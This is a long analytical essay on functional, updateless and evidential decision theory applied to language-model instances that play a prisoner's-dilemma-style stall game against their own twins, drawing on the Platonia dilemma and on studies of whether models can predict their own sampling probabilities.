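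Soares and Levinstein also do this in a problem from the philosopher Arif Ahmed. Death will come for the agent tomorrow, in Damascus or Aleppo, and has already chosen the city where he predicts she will be. She values her survival at $1,000. She can go to either city for free, or pay $1 to let a truly random coin decide. Death can foresee whether she will buy the coin but not how it will land. If she picks a city herself, Death will be there, so an FDT agent buys the coin, which has an expected value of 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. Death's prediction depends on her decision to buy the coin but not on the result of the toss.

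Sampled twins have the same structure if their common output is a probability p. Each draws its own card with probability p, so a and b both equal p and the expected profit is again p. The best output is p = 1, and an instance can find this without a prior. With some other payoffs, the best p lies between 0 and 1.

Here the functional and evidential views clearly disagree. If an instance learns that p is 0.7, an evidential theorist slashes. An FDT agent compares the profit of 0.7 from this output with the profit of 1 from an output of 1, and concludes that the function should output 1.

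But it isn't clear that an instance can set p. In Yudkowsky and Soares's twin dilemma, the FDT agent begins, "My twin and I follow the same course of reasoning—this one." A sampled instance can't assume this, because its twin may write a different chain of thought and reach a different conclusion. The twins share a network that could produce either text. If an instance concludes that p should be 1, its text is still only one of the many possible texts whose probabilities add up to p.

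Treating p as an output makes the most sense when the answer is a single token, because the network then computes p directly. But in that case the instance has written no reasoning in which it could choose a value for p.

### A common decision and imperfect execution

Yudkowsky and Soares remark that randomness weakens the dependence between two agents without eliminating it. This suggests that the twins may instead reach the same decision, with chance affecting only whether each carries it out. Suppose each twin independently does the opposite of what the function outputs with probability e. If the output is "hold", then a, b and the expected profit all equal 1 − e. If it is "slash", all three equal e. The FDT agent therefore chooses to hold whenever e is below 1/2. With a 20% error rate, the expected profit is 0.8 from holding and 0.2 from slashing.

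Topper calculates the effect of an imperfect match differently. He supposes that two agents' decisions are 80% correlated, meaning that the other agent makes the same choice with probability 0.8. The agent's own action follows its decision with certainty. His payoffs are the standard ones multiplied by 3, with 4 added, so the choice is the same as at the fair. In the fair's units, holding is worth 2 × 0.8 − 1 = 0.6 and slashing is worth 2 × 0.2 = 0.4. The agent holds, but it would slash if the chance of a match fell below 75%. Holding has a smaller lead than in the previous example because errors here reduce only the benefit of deciding to hold, whereas errors in the instance's own card also reduced the loss from that decision.

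Topper uses one number for how similar the twins are, how sure they are of being twins, or the fixed rate at which both play a mixed strategy. An analysis of sampled twins must keep these three quantities separate. If each twin independently takes one of two actions with a fixed probability p of 0.9, their actions match 82% of the time. But if an instance's decision cannot change p, these matches are no reason for an FDT agent to hold.

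Soares and Levinstein discuss a case in which the function controls the action only some of the time. An agent is deciding whether to shoot a despot, which would on average improve life in her country by 2. With probability y, a built-in disposition determines what she does, whatever FDT recommends, so the recommendation to shoot adds an average of 2 × (1 − y). A stronger disposition reduces this gain, but FDT still recommends shooting.

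For sampled twins, suppose that a share r of the model's samples go through the reasoning that an instance is now following, and that the rest answer from habit. If the instance assumes that it is reasoning this way, a conclusion to hold raises a by 1 and b by r. The gain is 2r − 1, so the instance holds only if r is above 1/2. If it instead evaluates the conclusion without assuming that its own card will follow from it, a and b both rise by r. The gain is then 2r − r = r, so it holds however small r is. For example, if r is 0.3, holding loses 0.4 on the first calculation and gains 0.3 on the second.

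The functional formula supports the second calculation, as it did with the random number. But this requires an instance to ignore that it is reasoning this way, even though it can see the reasoning in its own text.

### Which function do the twins share?

MacAskill (2019) argues in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* that there is often no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm. He imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one doesn't. If the minus sign means the same thing abroad, the foreign calculator computes the negative of each answer, but if it means the opposite, both calculators compute the same answers and display them differently.

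Exact twins largely avoid this problem. They have the same weights and code and write in the same language, so any interpretation that fits one fits the other. But the objection returns in another form, because several descriptions of what they compute are equally accurate:

| What the instance sets | Effect on its twin | Choice at the fair |
|---|---|---|
| Its action for its own random number, taken as given | almost none | slash |
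| Its response to every random number | the twin follows the same policy | hold |
| The probability p | the twin has the same p | hold |
| A common decision, with errors at rate e | the twin follows it, apart from errors | hold if e is below 1/2 |

At the fair, whether the twin's card depends on the instance's decision is a question about the twins, and the instance can't answer it by choosing the description that would bring the most utility. Yudkowsky and Soares judge decision theories by how much utility they bring, which might seem to favour the descriptions that lead to holding. Topper's simulation might seem to support those descriptions too. With 90% accurate signals and equal numbers of each type, FDT agents average 6.8 points in the first generation and agents that always defect average 6.1. But Topper builds the shared function into his simulation, so these scores can't show whether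 the twins at the fair share one.

MacAskill also objects that small physical differences can abruptly change what FDT recommends. Suppose one sheet says "left stall" and the other says "right stall". The instances now have different inputs, so an agent that applies the formula strictly treats their outputs as separate and slashes. It would have held if the sheets had been identical. Soares and Levinstein want the outputs of similar algorithms to vary together, but they acknowledge that nobody has a full theory of this similarity. Without one, we can't use FDT to determine how much a changed word or a slightly different set of weights should matter.

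Abram Demski replied to MacAskill that FDT was meant as an umbrella term for a family of theories, so its vagueness was partly deliberate. He recommended UDT as a more concrete version and added that other theories have similar problems, including evidential theory when an agent is a program that can prove too much about its own actions. His reply is a fair defence of the research programme, but it leaves open which row of the table an FDT agent should use.

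### Supposing that the function had a different output

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a journal. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, he objects that an FDT agent has to suppose that a function gives an output it doesn't give, which is mathematically false. In ordinary mathematics, anything follows from a falsehood, so supposing that FDT recommends taking both boxes would imply both that the closed box is empty and that it contains a million dollars.

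Schwarz also asks what the agent should hold fixed when it imagines the function giving a different output for one problem, and whether the output for another problem would stay the same. The argument for slashing assumes that the response to one random number would change while the response to the twin's number stayed the same. This assumption is odd for a language model, which has no separate setting for each random number. A change in its weights large enough to alter one response would probably alter many others.

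Nate Soares defends impossible suppositions in MIRI's *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent*. Any deterministic algorithm that compares its options has to consider actions that it won't take. Causal theorists do this too, so he thinks the question is which impossibilities to imagine.

This reply is weaker for sampled twins. When p is strictly between 0 and 1, the same weights and sheet could produce either card, depending on the random draws. A causal theorist can therefore compare holding with slashing without supposing anything mathematically false, but an FDT agent does suppose something mathematically false if it imagines that p is 1 when its weights, prompt and settings make it 0.7.

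Yudkowsky and Soares also point out that mathematicians can reason sensibly about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false. The comparison applies to an instance that doesn't know p, but not to one that has already worked out that p is 0.7.

Schwarz suggests that an agent could instead suppose, "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". A sampled instance could suppose that it runs on a model that always holds in this situation. Different training could have made this true, so the supposition doesn't contradict mathematics. The twin runs on the same model and would hold too, so the instance would make the same choice as it would by setting p to 1. This approach still needs to justify why the instance should choose as if it could decide what kind of model it is.

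Schwarz thinks that cooperating with a twin for these reasons is irrational. If we want agents that cooperate, he would rather design causal agents that care about one another. At the fair, a causal agent holds if it values the other stall's profit more than half as much as its own, regardless of p and of which function the twins share.

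## The updateless view: choosing one policy for every instance

The functional formula doesn't specify whether an instance sets its own card, its response to a random number or the probability p. The later version of updateless decision theory (UDT) specifies that the agent chooses a whole policy, comparing policies by their expected payoff before anyone draws a random number. At the standard fair, the best policy is to hold every time. With some other payoffs, the best policy is a mixture, and an instance that has seen its own draw can earn more by ignoring that draw.

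### From UDT1 to UDT1.1

Dai's original algorithm, UDT1, treats the world as a set of programs, some of which run the agent's own code. McAllister writes the algorithm out formally. When the agent receives an input X, it considers each possible output Y. A component that Dai calls a "mathematical intuition" supplies M(X, Y, E), the probability that the programs would run in a particular way E if the algorithm returned Y for that input. If U(E) is the utility of that course of events, the expected utility of Y is

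EU(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

and the agent returns the output with the highest total. Dai leaves open how the mathematical intuition would work.

*Towards a New Decision Theory* includes a problem called counterfactual mugging. An agent has $100, and a predictor tosses a coin. If it lands heads, the predictor asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, the predictor pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that sees heads and updates on it has nothing to gain by paying. A UDT1 agent still counts the tails case, so it pays if the predictor is reliable. An agent that pays ends up with nothing on heads and $10,100 on tails, an average of $5,050, while one that refuses has $100 either way.

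The LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* compares the theory, which Dai published on that forum, with evidential decision theory. Both kinds of agent condition on the action, but a UDT1 agent does not condition on its observations.

Dai later noticed that such an agent can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone copies the agent and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy sees its own number and chooses A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing if they choose alike.

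Copy 1 has to estimate what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it thinks choosing A means copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B means copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it thinks choosing A means copy 2 chooses B, both options are worth $10, so copy 1 may as well take A because it comes first in the alphabet. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also takes A. The copies get nothing under either assumption.

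A UDT1.1 agent puts its number aside and begins by comparing complete policies:

| Choice on seeing 1 | Choice on seeing 2 | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two policies tie, but both copies run the same code and so break the tie in the same way. Each then looks up its own number in the policy they have both selected. In McAllister's notation, the agent finds the mapping f with the highest

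EU(f) = Σ_E M(f, E) × U(E)

and only then uses its input X, returning f(X).

In a LessWrong example without a tie, an agent sees how a coin landed and chooses between $10 and $20, but it gets nothing if it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. A UDT1 agent that expects its counterpart in the other outcome to choose $10 will also choose $10. A UDT1.1 agent compares policies that cover both outcomes and always chooses $20.

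### The random draw as an input

Two sampled twins read the same prompt, so they have no numbers to tell them apart. But their random draws differ, and we can count a draw as part of the input, as one reading of functional theory does. A policy then assigns HOLD or SLASH to every possible draw. If the draws are independent, only p, the share of draws that lead to holding, affects the payoffs.

Dai treats randomness this way in *The Absent-Minded Driver* (2009), which discusses a puzzle by Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein. A driver comes to two identical intersections and can't remember whether he has already passed one. Turning off at the first is worth 0, turning off at the second is worth 4, and driving past both is worth 1. If he drives on with probability p each time, his expected payoff is

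p² + 4p(1 − p)

The driver's expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. A driver who never randomises gets at most 1. Dai's agent receives a random string as input at each intersection and returns EXIT for a third of the possible strings.

The driver's two decisions resemble those of twin instances. He must use the same policy at both intersections but would like to act differently at each, and separate random draws sometimes let him do so.

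### The value of a shared policy

Let V(p) be the average payoff to each twin when both follow p with independent draws. With T for defecting alone, R for joint cooperation, P for joint defection and S for cooperating alone,

V(p) = p²R + p(1 − p)(S + T) + (1 − p)²P

With the standard payoffs this again equals p, so the best policy is p = 1, and each stall earns 1.

Now raise the payoff for defecting alone to 10, as in some of the games used to train Kimi K2.6. Then

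V(p) = p² + 9p(1 − p) = 9p − 8p²

The slope, 9 − 16p, is zero at p = 9/16, or about 0.56. Each twin then earns 2.53 on average, compared with 1 if both always hold. They both hold 32% of the time, differ 49% of the time, and both slash 19% of the time. The mixture does better because twins that differ earn 9 between them, while twins that both hold earn 2. Each twin is equally likely to get the 10.

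For any prisoner's dilemma, certain cooperation is the best shared policy only if 2R is at least S + T. If two players differ and together earn more than two cooperators do, it pays to mix. With the other standard payoffs unchanged, this happens once T is above 3:

| Payoff for defecting alone | Best p | Value to each twin |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.13 |
| 10 | 0.56 | 2.53 |
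| 100 | 0.51 | 25.00 |

Hofstadter (1985), in *Sanity and Survival*, makes the same calculation for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The value is 1 + 3p − p², which rises all the way to p = 1, so he concludes that two players who know they reason alike should simply cooperate. His payoffs satisfy the condition, since 2 × 3 is more than 5 + 0.

The change from UDT1 to UDT1.1 matters when the temptation is 10. If each draw is one of 16 equally likely numbers, the best policies hold on exactly nine of them. A UDT1 agent that has drawn a 5 considers only what to do on a 5, and the answer depends on what it assumes about the other 15 numbers. If it assumes that it holds on eight of them, it should hold on the 5 as well, but if it assumes nine, it should slash. If it assumes that its reasoning will reach the same answer for every number, it compares only always holding with always slashing, and chooses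 always holding, which has a payoff of 1 instead of 2.53. UDT1 doesn't have this problem at the standard fair, because each extra number on which the twins hold adds 1/16 to the payoff whatever they do on the rest.

A UDT1.1 agent compares complete policies and finds a tie among thousands that hold on nine numbers. The twins don't need to break this tie in the same way. One could hold on 1 to 9 and the other on 8 to 16, and with independent draws their average payoffs would be the same.

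The economist John Roemer describes a similar way of choosing that doesn't involve computer programs. Roemer (2018) contrasts a Nash player, who takes the other players' strategies as given and looks for the best reply to them, with a Kantian player, who asks which single strategy she would most like everyone to play. He stresses that the Kantian player isn't an altruist and cooperates because that is the best way to reach her own goal. A stall concerned only with its own profit can likewise prefer p = 9/16, since V(p) is that stall's average profit.

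### When twins do better by acting differently

Suppose that the stalls each earn 1 if they post different cards and nothing if they post the same card. The value of a shared policy is

V(p) = 2p(1 − p)

which is at most 1/2, when p = 1/2. Deterministic twins with identical inputs always match, so they get nothing.

*For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2022) gives a similar example, in which two identical self-driving taxis can each take one group of people home or another group to work. The pair scores 2 if the taxis make different trips and 1 if they make the same trip. If both follow the same policy, the best they can do is each toss a fair coin, which gives an average score of 1.5. Assigning each taxi a different trip would score 2, but this requires some way to tell the taxis apart.

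Emmons and colleagues prove a result about games like this one, in which all players always receive the same payoff. If the players are interchangeable and no small change to their shared policy would improve it, then no single player can gain by departing from it, however large the departure. In the taxi game, for example, if one taxi tosses a fair coin, the other has a 50% chance of making a different trip whatever it does.

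They also identify broad classes of games in which such a mixture is unstable if players can change their strategies together but in different directions. For example, the taxis could stop flipping fair coins and take one trip each. Dai's numbered copies can make this kind of change because each has a number to look up. Twins with identical prompts can't, because only independent draws can make them act differently.

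### The Platonia dilemma

Hofstadter's *Platonia dilemma* extends the problem to 20 players. A trillionaire writes to 20 leading rational thinkers and offers a billion dollars to whoever replies by telegram within 48 hours. If nobody replies, or if two or more people do, nobody gets anything. The players may not communicate or agree to share the prize.

If all 20 reason identically and reach the same definite answer, they either all send telegrams or all stay silent, and the money goes unclaimed. Hofstadter's solution is for each to roll a die and send a telegram with probability p. The chance that exactly one telegram arrives is

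20 × p × (1 − p)^19

which is highest at p = 1/20. Someone then wins about 38% of the time. Nobody replies 36% of the time, and at least two people reply in the remaining 26%. Each player has a chance of just under 2% of becoming a billionaire.

The chance that somebody wins depends on the exact value of p. It falls to 27% at p = 1/10, and to about 1 in 52,000 if everyone tosses a fair coin. For N players the best p is 1/N, and the chance of success approaches 1/e, just under 37%, as N grows.

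A mixed policy is not always best, even when the ideal outcome requires the players to act differently. Emmons and colleagues describe ten robots that score 1 if they all choose action a, and slightly more than 1 if exactly one chooses b while the other nine choose c. If each robot chooses b with probability 1/10 and c otherwise, they get the higher score only 39% of the time, so the best shared policy is for all ten to choose a.

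The advantage of mixing in Hofstadter's game comes entirely from the independence of the rolls. The table gives the best result that a shared policy can achieve when all the players have the same draw, when their draws are independent, and when an organiser arranges the draws so that the players differ as the game requires:

| Game | Same draw | Independent draws | Arranged draws |
|---|---|---|---|
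| Standard fair, payoff to each | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Temptation of 10, payoff to each | 1 | 2.53 | 4.50 |
| Pays 1 only if the twins differ | 0 | 0.50 | 1 |
| Platonia, chance that someone wins | 0 | 38% | 100% |

A shared seed gave an evidential theorist who knows p a reason to cooperate, because it made the twins' actions match. In the last three games, the twins need to avoid matching. An updateless agent can therefore welcome separate draws, even though they also stop its own action from being evidence about its twin's once p is known.

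### The reward for departing from the policy

Suppose both twins face a temptation of 10 and each knows that p is 9/16. One of them now works out what each card is worth:

holding: 9/16 × 1 + 7/16 × (−1) = 0.13

slashing: 9/16 × 10 + 7/16 × 0 = 5.63

Slashing is worth 5.50 more, and this instance's own card gives it no new evidence about its twin. Causal and evidential decision theorists therefore both slash, so the best shared policy is not a Nash equilibrium. Yet if both twins always slash, each earns 0 instead of 2.53.

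This doesn't contradict the theorem about common payoffs, because the twins receive different amounts when they act differently. The Platonia dilemma shows what a common payoff changes. Suppose the 20 players would split the prize equally, so that each cares only whether exactly one telegram arrives. If the other 19 each roll a die and send with probability 1/20, a player who sends gives the group a 38% chance of winning. Staying silent gives the same chance, because exactly one of the other 19 may send, so no player has a reason to ignore the die.

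Under Hofstadter's actual rules, the winner keeps everything. A player who rolls "stay silent" gets nothing by obeying the roll but has a 38% chance of winning a billion dollars by sending a telegram anyway. Every other player who rolls "stay silent" can make the same calculation. If they all act on it, 20 telegrams arrive and nobody wins.

The absent-minded driver's case is easier than the stalls' because the payoff from both decisions goes to him. If he recalculates at an intersection, allowing for the chance that it is the second, one natural formula gives him a p other than 2/3. Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry rejected that formula and proposed another rule for choosing at an intersection, under which 2/3 remains an acceptable choice. No similar change of rule would make it worthwhile for a stall to lose money for its neighbour's benefit.

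### Can one instance choose a distribution?

An instance posts a single card, HOLD or SLASH, and its weights, prompt and settings determined p before it started. A critic can therefore say that V(p) ranks options that no instance has. An instance that has just drawn "hold" can also work out that slashing would yield more.

An updateless theorist answers that the decision belongs to the algorithm, not to a single run of it. *Another attempt to explain UDT* (2010) summarizes the idea as "You're all your copies at once" and describes an agent that wakes up without knowing whether it is Monday or Tuesday, and acts as if it were both. An instance at the fair would similarly reason as if it were on both sides of the table and had every possible draw. Choosing p then means choosing what the code does in all those cases, and each card is the policy's output for one draw.

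Hofstadter says many people object, "What if my roll comes up bad?" He replies that a player who ignores a bad roll never decided to abide by the die, whatever she told herself beforehand. For players who fear temptation, he imagines a button that rolls a simulated die and immediately sends or withholds the player's name depending on the result, so that they can't reconsider.

When the answer is a single token, a sampler works like that button, because no further reasoning comes between the draw and the card. The instance can't depart from its draw, but it also writes no reasoning in which it could pick 9/16.

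If the instance reasons in writing first, it can arrive at 9/16, but then it has to randomize its final answer in that proportion, which current models do badly. In *Do Language Models Mix?*, Foster (2026) told six models to choose one letter with a stated probability between 1% and 99%, and another letter otherwise. Without a random number generator, none of them reliably matched the stated probabilities. Showing them a record of their earlier choices didn't solve the problem. *Failure to Mix* (2025) reports similar difficulties.

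Foster also had the models play matching pennies, in which one player wins if the two choices match and the other wins if they differ. In the version where both should choose each action half the time, the model Gemma 4, reasoning before it answered, played the matching role 1,440 times and chose whichever action the prompt listed first every time. Each action came up half the time overall only because Foster had varied the order in the prompts. Twins read the same prompt in the same order, so two instances that behaved like this would earn nothing in a game that rewards them only when they differ, even though an average over many prompts would suggest an ideal p of 1/2.

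Performance improved sharply when Foster gave the models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. An instance with such a tool could hold whenever the number was below 0.5625. The random number would then be an ordinary input, which the network reads before answering. This also makes the bad roll a real problem, because an instance can read 0.41 and still post SLASH, even though its policy requires it to hold. Foster even tells the models in the prompt that their final answer counts as the decision, rather than the tool's result.

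In the task with stated probabilities, the models had no opponent and no prize, so they gained nothing by ignoring the number. Their success with the tool shows that they can follow a random draw, but not whether they would follow one that leaves them 5.50 worse off.

### What following through requires

Hofstadter's reply shows only that an instance which always slashes after drawing "hold" isn't following p = 9/16. It doesn't support his further suggestion that the instance should follow it. A player who never decided to follow p = 9/16, facing a twin who did, earns 5.63.

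The updateless theorist adds that any reason for one instance to ignore the draw applies equally to its twin. Suppose each instance ignores a draw of "hold" with probability d, so that it actually holds with probability 9/16 × (1 − d). Each twin then earns 2.53 if d is 0, 1.90 if d is 1/2 and nothing if d is 1, so the best shared policy is never to ignore the draw.

A causal theorist will reject this answer because it evaluates d the way V(p) evaluated p, by assuming that both twins' habits change together. This instance can ignore its own draw once without changing its twin's d, and it will be better off for doing so. Adding a stage at which the instance decides whether to comply only moves the disagreement to that stage.

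The updateless reply therefore depends on a view about which reasons still count at the moment of action. According to LessWrong, a UDT agent is supposed to act as if it had made every commitment it would have liked to make, even those it didn't think of in advance. Suppose Alice threatens to hunt Bob down if he steals from her. If he steals anyway, carrying out the threat only leaves her worse off, but an updateless Alice does it if people seldom steal from those who follow through. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* proposes to treat such behaviour as "cooperating with your past self", a consideration separate from decision theory. On that account, someone can agree that slashing is the better act for an instance that has drawn "hold" and still think the instance should keep to the policy.

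Keeping to a policy requires a larger sacrifice when the inputs reveal who will lose. Suppose the temptation is 10, and one sheet reads "left stall" while the other reads "right stall". An agent that chooses a policy before reading its sheet, and is equally likely to get either stall, does best to hold on the left and slash on the right, or the reverse. Each policy has an expected payoff of (10 − 1)/2 = 4.50, compared with 2.53 from independent draws. If the code breaks the tie by having the right stall slash, the instance on the left posts HOLD, knowing it will lose 1 and its neighbour will earn 10.

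Emmons and colleagues, following the philosopher John Rawls and the economist John Harsanyi, use the term *veil of ignorance* for the position of someone who sets a policy before knowing the players' roles. The left-hand instance has to keep reasoning from behind that veil after it has read its sheet, and it has to treat the profit it might have made on the right as its own. An instance that wants the left stall in particular to do well has no reason to do this, and the average of 4.50 is the wrong measure for it.

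A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* imagines two people who each design an AI to play one prisoner's dilemma against the other's, with both programs hidden. The commenter thinks each designer should program the AI to defect, because a designer who would defect in person has no reason to want anything else from a program. If the two stall owners at the fair wrote their own programs independently, each could reason the same way and write one that slashes. V(p) is relevant because neither owner writes the program. One model runs both stalls, so the developer who trains it is best placed to choose p for both, though training doesn't necessarily push p towards the value that maximizes V(p).

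## Whether an instance can know its own distribution while it decides

An instance doesn't need to know p, the probability that the model holds, to see that always holding is the best shared policy. The evidential argument for holding works only if the instance is unsure enough about p, so the argument depends partly on how well language models can predict themselves.

Much of the research on this asks whether a model has *privileged access* to its own behaviour. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) sets the usual standard: the model should predict its own behaviour better than another model with the same information. The evidential argument requires only that the instance's estimate of p be accurate. An instance that read p in a public log would learn as little from its own card as one that found p by introspection. Privileged access matters at the fair because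 an instance there usually has no log, only its general knowledge of language models and whatever it can tell about itself.

### Predicting a single answer

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts. Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, predicted Llama correctly only 31.8% of the time. The method failed for long outputs, and the trained models showed no clear gain in coordinating with themselves.

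*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) objects that these models needed special training and that such comparisons should control for how similar the two models are. A model is more similar to itself than to any other model, so it might predict itself well for the same reason it would predict a near-copy well. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than others, but finds no proof that they do so by monitoring their own processing. This objection matters less at the fair, where an accurate estimate of p is equally useful whatever its source.

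Later experiments give conflicting evidence on whether the advantage exists. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) reports that after Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B were trained on data about themselves and each other, each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) reports that a model's explanation of its own answer helped observers predict its behaviour more than other models' explanations did, even when those models were stronger. In *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (2025), models had to give a different answer from one they had given earlier but could no longer see. Many did so more often than random variation in their answers would explain, and most models that switched usually moved to their second choice, which suggests that they had some idea of their first. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey,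 calls the evidence for privileged access mixed.

### Predicting a frequency

An instance that correctly predicts "I will probably hold" still doesn't know whether p, its probability of holding, is 0.6 or 0.99. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tests whether models can estimate such frequencies. In one task, a model reads a prompt and estimates how often its answers would have a given feature. Claude Opus 4.7 gave a 92% chance that its code for a small programming problem would call one of a list of built-in functions, but only one of five samples did. Five samples are few, but if the true rate had been 92%, a result this low would occur in about one of every 5,000 sets of five.

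Reinforcement learning improved the models' scores but mostly gave them no advantage in predicting themselves. A trained Qwen model could predict Llama's behaviour better than a trained Llama model could.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) ran a larger test with twelve model configurations and nine behavioural evaluations. They measured how often each model showed a behaviour under different conditions, such as how often it abandoned a correct answer when a user objected, and correlated these rates with the model's predictions of them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the predictions tracked the rates perfectly.

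| What the predictor saw | Model predicting itself | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| A description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16, asked about AI agents in general |
| The model's measured rates in other conditions | 0.19 | 0.28, another model reading the same rates |
| The exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28, asked about AI agents in general |

The models seem to base their answers on a general theory of AI assistants. The answers are also biased in the model's favor. Where a high rate was harmful, models given only a description put their own rate 15 percentage points below a generic agent's. An instance that considers holding the decent choice might therefore overestimate p.

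*Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to the situation at the fair, because its models predict a choice between two actions on a prompt they can read. The study averaged each model's choice probabilities over ten written chains of thought about an ethical dilemma, then asked the model to predict its eventual choice without reasoning first. GPT 5.2's predictions were much closer to the probabilities after reasoning than its immediate answers to the dilemma were. Across four kinds of task, models also predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them. But that average includes tasks such as guessing a secret word from clues, so it is weak evidence that a model has special knowledge of p.

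Blandfort and Pawar suggest an explanation that would fit both results. When a network computes the probabilities for one answer, the computation contains information about those probabilities, which the model can be trained to report. A rate across many situations exists only in the weights as a whole. By this reasoning, an instance that answers in a single token is more likely to know p than one that reasons first, because no single step computes the overall probability of holding across all the chains of thought it might write.

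Models are better at describing the range of answers they might give when they can see their own samples. Kirchhof, Füger and colleagues (2025), in *Self-reflective Uncertainties*, asked 16 models to summarise all the answers they might give to a factual question. These summaries were generally no better than a single answer at representing what the model would say. When one large Qwen model reasoned before summarising, its summary listed several possibilities for 36% of the questions even though its samples all agreed. Nearly every model summarised better after seeing 10 or 20 of its own samples, but an outsider could have learned from those samples too.

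An instance also cannot find p by deciding what it should be, because models are poor at following a chosen probability. In *Sample What You Say*, Arabi, Smith and Yadav (2026) asked a small Qwen model to toss a coin that lands heads 0.5% of the time. The model's probability of answering heads was 67.8%, although it could usually state such distributions correctly.

Current models thus often misjudge their frequencies when they have no record, which undermines the assumption of self-knowledge in Demski's theorem. But an evidential theorist needs more than this to choose to hold. Suppose an instance expects p to be 0.5 and thinks its estimate is typically off by about 0.2, so its prior has a standard deviation of 0.2. The correlation ρ between the two cards is then 0.04 / 0.25 = 0.16. That is too weak for the standard fair, where ρ must exceed 0.5, but the instance would hold if holding brought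 its neighbour more than 6.25 times what it cost the instance.

An instance's own action gives it evidence about its twin's only to the extent that it is uncertain about p, its probability of taking that action. It may be less uncertain than its record of errors warrants. In Blandfort and Pawar's study, Llama 3.3 70B predicted that it would abandon a correct answer 0% of the time in every subject. An instance equally sure of its p would find almost no evidence in its own action, even if its estimate was badly wrong.

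### Probabilities for one's own acts

Some philosophers think that a deliberating agent shouldn't have probabilities for its own acts. Isaac Levi held that deliberation crowds out prediction, and Wolfgang Spohn argued in the 1970s that a decision model should contain no such probabilities. In one argument for this view, an instance is indifferent between holding and slashing, and someone offers it a ticket that pays $1 if it holds. It can pay 99 cents for the ticket and then hold. It would pay the same for a ticket on slashing, so the two prices add up to nearly $2, although the probabilities of the two acts can't add up to more than 1.

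Levi also worried about an agent that is certain it will choose rationally. Once it sees which option is best, it must give the others probability zero, and then they are no longer options it can compare.

James Joyce replied that the bets show only that betting is a poor way to measure these beliefs, because a bet changes the agent's reasons for acting. He thinks that deliberating agents can have probabilities for their acts, and that these change as they make up their minds. Alan Hájek also defends such probabilities, because people often have good evidence about what they will choose and don't lose it when they begin to deliberate.

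Joyce and Hájek's position is easier to accept for sampled models. A person can estimate p from a log, and an instance that reads the same log has no obvious reason to ignore it. Levi's worry is also weaker here, because both cards remain possible whenever p is strictly between 0 and 1.

Banning these probabilities would change less than one might expect. To compare its two cards, an evidential theorist needs only the chance that the twin holds if she holds and the chance that it holds if she slashes. Under the uniform prior, these are 2/3 and 1/3. If she also thinks that her twin has a 1/2 chance of holding overall, her probability x of holding must satisfy

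2x/3 + (1 − x)/3 = 1/2

so x is 1/2. A consistent ban would thus have to stop the instance from estimating what its twin will do as well. It makes more difference when an instance predicts its own choice partway through its reasoning, as in the next problem.

### When the conclusion becomes evidence

Suppose an instance at the standard fair has the Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior. Its ρ is 0.83, so it concludes that it should hold. Because its twin probably reasons the same way, the instance might count its own conclusion as one observed hold. Its prior then becomes Beta(1.1, 0.1), which gives the twin a 92% chance of holding but lowers ρ to 0.45. Holding is now worth 0.91 and slashing 1.00, so the instance concludes that it should slash instead.

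When the instance counts this second conclusion as another observation, ρ falls to 0.31 and the instance still prefers to slash. Uncertainty about p had led it to cooperate, but concluding that it should cooperate seems to have removed that uncertainty.

An evidential theorist can object that the instance has miscounted its observations. The twin will post one card, when it finishes reasoning. The thought "my twin will probably hold, so I can safely slash" is a further step in that reasoning, and the twin can take it too. An instance that slashes for this reason therefore has evidence that its twin slashes too. Its action would be no evidence about the twin only if it were a slip, in which the instance firmly concludes that it should hold but the sampler draws SLASH.

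So the instance has to ask what a slash would most likely mean. Suppose it believes that the model has settled on holding and slashes only by accident, with probability e. It keeps a small doubt, with probability w, that the model has really settled on slashing and holds only by accident, also with probability e. If the instance slashes, the odds that the model has settled on slashing rather than holding become

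w(1 − e) : (1 − w)e

These odds are even when w equals e. At the standard fair, the instance therefore holds roughly when its doubt about the model is larger than the chance of a slip:

| Chance of a slip, e | Doubt about the model, w | Twin holds if I hold | Twin holds if I slash | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | 0.999 | 0.02 | hold |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.50 | slash, by 0.02 |
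| 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.90 | slash |

An expectation that the model holds is stable only in the first row, where the instance does hold. In the other rows the instance slashes, and it has to give up the expectation once it realises that its twin slashes for the same reason. An expectation that the model slashes is stable if w, now the doubt that the model has settled on holding, is smaller than e. If w is larger, holding would be strong enough evidence that the twin also holds to make the instance hold, contrary to its expectation.

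A larger benefit makes cooperation more stable. If holding gives the neighbour ten times what the holder loses, w needs to be only a little more than a ninth of e.

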